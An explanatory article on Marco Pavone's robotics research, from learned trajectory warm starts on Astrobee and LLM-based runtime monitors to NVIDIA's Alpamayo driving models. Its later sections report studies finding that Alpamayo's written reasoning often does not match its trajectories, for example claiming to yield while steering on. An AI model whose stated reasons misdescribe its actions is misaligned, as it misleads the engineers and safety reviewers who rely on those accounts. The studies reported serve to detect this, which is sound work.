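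| Type of movement | Straight-line start | Learned start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight moves | 8.3 s | 8.9 s | +7% |
| Moves with rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s | −58% |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s | −51% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s | +13% |

The lack of a gain on straight moves is unsurprising because that problem is convex and a straight line is already a good initial guess. The result for unfamiliar obstacles matters more. The network often produced paths that went straight through them, which GuSTO then had to repair. Banerjee and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and starting from a straight line instead. All of these averages are based on few runs, since the 18 trajectories were split among four types.

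They also write that both starts led to the same final trajectory, but their averages don't quite support this. Trajectories from the learned start took 32% less control effort with familiar obstacles and 12% more with unfamiliar ones. One would expect such differences from an optimizer that settles on the best solution near its starting point.

The optimizer's safety limits also depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's position. Astrobee finds its position by recognizing visual features of the cabin, and in places with few features it drifted off course even when its plan was good. The team chose areas with more features, kept rotation to a minimum and had operators ready to take over.

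Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) reports planning "50-60% faster," which is true of two of the four types of movement. It also quotes Banerjee calling this the first time AI had helped control a robot on the station. The US Naval Research Laboratory has a claim to a different first. In a paper on their APIARY experiment, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report that the laboratory flew Astrobee on May 27, 2025 with a controller trained by trial and error in simulation. That network controlled the robot directly, while the Stanford network only gave an optimizer its starting point.

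### Planning from written commands

After the Astrobee test, Pavone said his lab would try more powerful models, "the same kinds used in modern language tools and self-driving systems." His group was already working on these models, called transformers, with Simone D'Amico's Space Rendezvous Lab at Stanford. They build a trajectory one step at a time, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, including Pavone, 2025) added written commands. An operator types a command such as "Execute a rapid left-side bypass," the transformer produces a trajectory, and an optimizer looks for a safe one close to it. A separate monitor rejects commands too unlike those in the training data.

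In simulations of a robot gliding across a table among obstacles, 52% to 85% of the transformer's own trajectories were safe, depending on the maneuver. With the optimizer, the system found a safe trajectory in at least 98% of cases for every maneuver, and at least 95% of these followed the command. The team also ran the system on a real robot on such a table.

A simulated approach to a satellite was much harder. The spacecraft had to stay at least 25 meters away, including for a full orbit if a thruster cut out partway through a burn. Only 7% to 26% of the transformer's trajectories met this standard before correction, while conventional first guesses almost never did.

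The optimizer also needs an objective that keeps its path close to the transformer's trajectory. When the researchers had it minimize fuel instead, it still found safe paths across the table, but none of them satisfied the commands to move fast.

In 2026, a Stanford team without Pavone used learned first guesses to help plan how a spacecraft reaches for a tumbling object with a robotic arm (Takubo, Adang and colleagues, *Transformer-Based Warm-Starting for Feasible and Optimal Terminal Approach to Tumbling Objects*). Across 300 simulated approaches, computed on the kind of small processor a spacecraft might carry, the guesses cut the optimizer's iterations by up to 32% and its running time by 16%. The study assumed that the spacecraft knows exactly how the object is tumbling, but with real debris it would have to measure this. In October, Pavone co-authored *PLUTO* (2026), on an AI agent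 that helps engineers design rendezvous trajectories interactively, and *OrbitTAMP* (2026), on using language models to plan both the tasks and the motions of a rendezvous.

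## Self-driving research at NVIDIA and the case for its safety

Like the network that suggested trajectories to Astrobee, a learned driving system is least reliable in situations unlike its training data. But nobody can write down every rule an optimizer would need to correct it on a road. Self-driving perception has failed on familiar objects in strange contexts, including a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off.

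Pavone has worked on two ways to handle such out-of-distribution situations. At Stanford, his group developed runtime monitors, separate programs that check an autonomous system as it runs and trigger a safe response when they detect signs of a problem. At NVIDIA, he leads research on driving models that reason in words about the scene around the car.

### A fast check and a slow one

A large language model can often identify a burning rooftop as a bad place to land, even if no drone has encountered one before, but it may take seconds to respond. Sinha, Elhafsi, Pavone and colleagues therefore split the monitor's job into two parts in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). They named the system AESOP, after the author of "The Tortoise and the Hare."

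The fast check looks for anything unusual. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for descriptions with similar meanings. The monitor compares this embedding, *e*, with stored embeddings *e*ᵢ from earlier operations that went well. The simplest anomaly score is

*s*(*e*) = −maxᵢ cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ)

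where the cosine is near 1 for similar scenes. The score is high when even the closest stored scene is a poor match. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 95% of normal scenes fall below it, which means accepting a false alarm on roughly one normal scene in twenty.

An alarm starts the slow check, in which a larger language model uses the description to choose between continuing and switching to one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

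To keep those fallbacks available, the planner computes the normal route and a path to each safe place at every step. The fallback paths must be identical for the first *K* steps, where *K* is the longest time the language model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down, so every option is still open when the answer comes. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone then reaches the chosen place within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the answer arrives on time and that the drone moves as its mathematical model predicts, and it doesn't show that the language model chose well.

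In 500 simulated drone flights, the system always reached the chosen place. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay did so 23% of the time, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger did so 15% of the time. The researchers tested the language model separately, on written scenarios for an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

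The delay was a serious limitation. On a real drone's computer, the object detector and small language model together took about 0.05 seconds. A step-by-step answer over the internet took an average of 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. The simulation had allowed 1.5 seconds. A car at highway speed travels more than 90 meters in 3.1 seconds.

For self-driving cars, the researchers tested only whether the monitor could spot anomalies in a driving simulator. The best text-based version caught 95% of them with 5% false alarms, but it received a perfect list of the objects in view. A version working directly from images caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. When the researchers limited its stored scenes to routes that never passed an anomaly, it raised false alarms on 57% of normal scenes because it reacted to unfamiliar streets as well as strange objects.

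Those language models are now old, and the delay has shrunk. By November 2026, NVIDIA had a driving model that could reason and plan on a car's own computer in under 0.2 seconds. Its reasoning is much shorter than GPT-4's was, and the reasoning is part of the system that drives the car, not an independent check on that system.

### How Alpamayo learned to drive

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and text and output actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by an NVIDIA team, describes the version that introduced Chain-of-Causation. This is NVIDIA's name for short written reasoning that links what the car sees to its driving decision. When the car approaches roadworks, for example, the model might generate text explaining that the car is nudging right to avoid the barriers. It then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

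A separate part of the network, the action expert, produces the trajectory. It starts with random numbers and refines them in a few steps into accelerations and curvatures that a car can follow. It can use both the written reasoning and the model's internal representation of the images, so information from the images can reach the trajectory without passing through the text.

The team found that the explanations in earlier driving datasets were often vague ("be cautious") or cited events that had not yet happened, because the people or programs labeling a video had seen all of it. For its own 700,000 video segments, the team had labelers identify causes from the two seconds before a decision. The labelers then used the next six seconds to choose the decision from a fixed list, which included yielding and changing lanes. People were to label or check about a tenth of the data, and AI models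 labeled the rest.

Training had three stages:

1. The team started from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model designed for physical AI and already trained partly on driving videos, and taught it to output trajectories, using recordings of human driving.
2. It trained the model on the labeled segments to write its reasoning before giving a trajectory.
3. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favors those that score best. Another AI model graded the reasoning, a set of rules checked whether the text and trajectory agreed, and a third score rewarded trajectories that were smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

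To test whether reasoning helps, the team compared a model after the second stage with one trained on the same segments to output only trajectories. Each model proposed six trajectories, and the score was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. With route directions, reasoning reduced this error from 0.834 to 0.794 meters on ordinary segments and from 0.994 to 0.868 meters on difficult ones. Scoring only the closest trajectory makes both models look more accurate than they would be in a real car, which has to commit to one.

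This was an open-loop test against recorded driving. The team also ran a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions change what it sees next, on 75 difficult scenarios in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator:

| Measure | Trajectory only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
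| Same, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The clearest gain is in staying on the road. NVIDIA also advertises a 25% reduction in close encounters, but that is a drop from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. The last row shows almost no change.

Reasoning also takes time. On a powerful graphics card, the model needed 99 milliseconds per plan, 70 of them to write roughly 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Without reasoning, it needed 29 milliseconds.

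### From a large model to one that fits in a car

Alpamayo 2 Super is much larger. NVIDIA says it has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and can use up to seven cameras. Besides reasoning and a trajectory, it outputs a "meta-action," such as yielding or changing lanes, and can label driving videos for training other models. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it as a teacher for the models that go into cars. Alpamayo 2 Super's best-of-six error was 0.911 meters on 1,434 difficult samples, which isn't directly comparable to Alpamayo-R1's 0.868 meters on a different test set.

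Pavone and his colleague Boris Ivanovic introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge in NVIDIA's post *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). The model has 2 billion parameters and runs on NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. It writes out its reasoning only when needed, which saves computing on routine stretches. According to the post's AI-generated summary, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory. A car at 50 kilometers per hour moves between two and three meters in that time.

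Pavone and Ivanovic also report that reinforcement learning in AlpaGym, NVIDIA's system for closed-loop training, improved the model's closed-loop driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without this training. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often the model still fails. It also doesn't mean 48.9% fewer crashes on real roads.

A smaller model may also reason less well. To measure this, the developers used AlpaJudge, a model that grades written reasoning and is calibrated against human judgments. One version compares the reasoning with a reference answer, and another works without one. The developers also used AlpaJudge to help choose training examples and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

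### Pavone's approach to safety

In *la Repubblica*, Pavone set out the goal of robots that stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee, and his publications show how he hopes to reach it. He, Sinha and colleagues argue for a language model that monitors the driver in parallel, because they consider it "virtually impossible" for standard engineering to cover every rare case. One of his posts for NVIDIA describes "an important gap between training and deployment" and explains how to train Alpamayo in a closed loop, so that the model learns from the consequences of its mistakes in simulation before it drives on a road.

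NVIDIA combines such methods in a safety system called Halos. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a set of hardware, software, tools and models that spans the computers used for training, for simulation and in the car. One of its inputs is Chain-of-Causation text. According to NVIDIA, this text helps developers connect a model's observations to its actions and supports safety work in line with ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles.

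That makes it important whether the text gives the real reason for a decision.

### Does the written reasoning drive the car?

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some driving models may produce a trajectory and then a plausible explanation for it, or derive the two independently from the images. An engineer reading the text would then learn little about why the car braked.

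Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) by changing the text while keeping the images the same. For example, they could change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and see whether the trajectory moved. Because any change of wording can shift the output a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In Alpamayo 1.5, a model from earlier in 2026, changing the meaning moved the trajectory by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 meters. This was 14% to 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras, and they concluded that the reasoning was weakly coupled to the driving.

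However, blanking every camera is an extreme comparison. Altering the text still moved the car's position by 1.6 to 2.1 meters by the end of the trajectory, about half the width of a lane if the shift was sideways. The text therefore influences the trajectory, though much less than the images do. A separate study, VLADriveBench, also found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions.

In a more striking result, Manalu and colleagues found 155 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, but its trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71 of them, slightly less than half. This probably overstates the problem, because they judged direction by where the trajectory ended. A small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could therefore count as a contradiction.

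*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a monitor that handles bends by measuring the trajectory relative to the lane. The researchers also examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand. In a third of them, the text was unreliable, usually because it made claims about the scene that the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although the monitor often raised false alarms and some unsafe trajectories matched their text. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

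A model that explains a scene well doesn't necessarily drive well either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested whether 13 models, ten of them built for driving, could identify which objects in a scene affected the car and predict what would happen if the scene changed. Models that answered better were no better at adapting their trajectories to the changes.

Pavone has contributed to the criticism himself as a senior author of Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, which used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. Trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers also used AI to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded properly in both its text and its trajectory in only 4.6% of cases.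 In one failure, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down.

Foutter and colleagues trained their own model with a critic, Pinocchio, that penalizes reasoning that is inconsistent with the scene, with itself or with the trajectory. The model responded properly in 7.6% of cases, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The test had 66 scenes, so that is about five successes compared with three. The edited images may also have confused the models, and all the tests were open-loop.

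The Alpamayo team's best reply is the agreement check it used in reinforcement learning. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the share of outputs in which text and trajectory agreed fell from 62% to 53% after rewarding the model only for good reasoning, and rose to 85% with an added reward for agreement. But the check measures only whether the two match, so a model that chose a trajectory first and then described it accurately would score 100%.

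The text-editing experiment offers better evidence that such training helps. Manalu and colleagues also tested a released version of Alpamayo-R1 that, by their account, had not been trained with reinforcement learning. When they negated its reasoning or replaced it with text from another scene, the model's trajectory moved by 0.10 meters or less, compared with about half a meter for Alpamayo 1.5, which had been trained that way. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased the text's effect on the trajectory, but not enough for a safety engineer to treat the text as a full account of the decision.

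### From simulation to the road

The simulated gains may not carry over to real traffic. The 75 scenarios in the Alpamayo-R1 test lasted 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes in all. Other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake or swerve in response to the car. The team also left out events that occurred after the car strayed more than four meters from the recorded route, because the simulated images become less realistic there.

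*Alpamayo-R1* reports that a test car drove through complex city traffic without human intervention, but gives no mileage. The test shows that the model can control a real car, though it can't show how often the model would cause a serious crash.

In *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Potter lists Bolt, Lucid, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, Volvo Cars and Einride as users of Hyperion, NVIDIA's set of computers and sensors for self-driving vehicles. As of late October 2026, none of NVIDIA's European robotaxi and freight projects was a full commercial service on public roads, and most still needed regulatory approval. Companies that use Hyperion may not be using Alpamayo, since they can run their own driving software on Hyperion.
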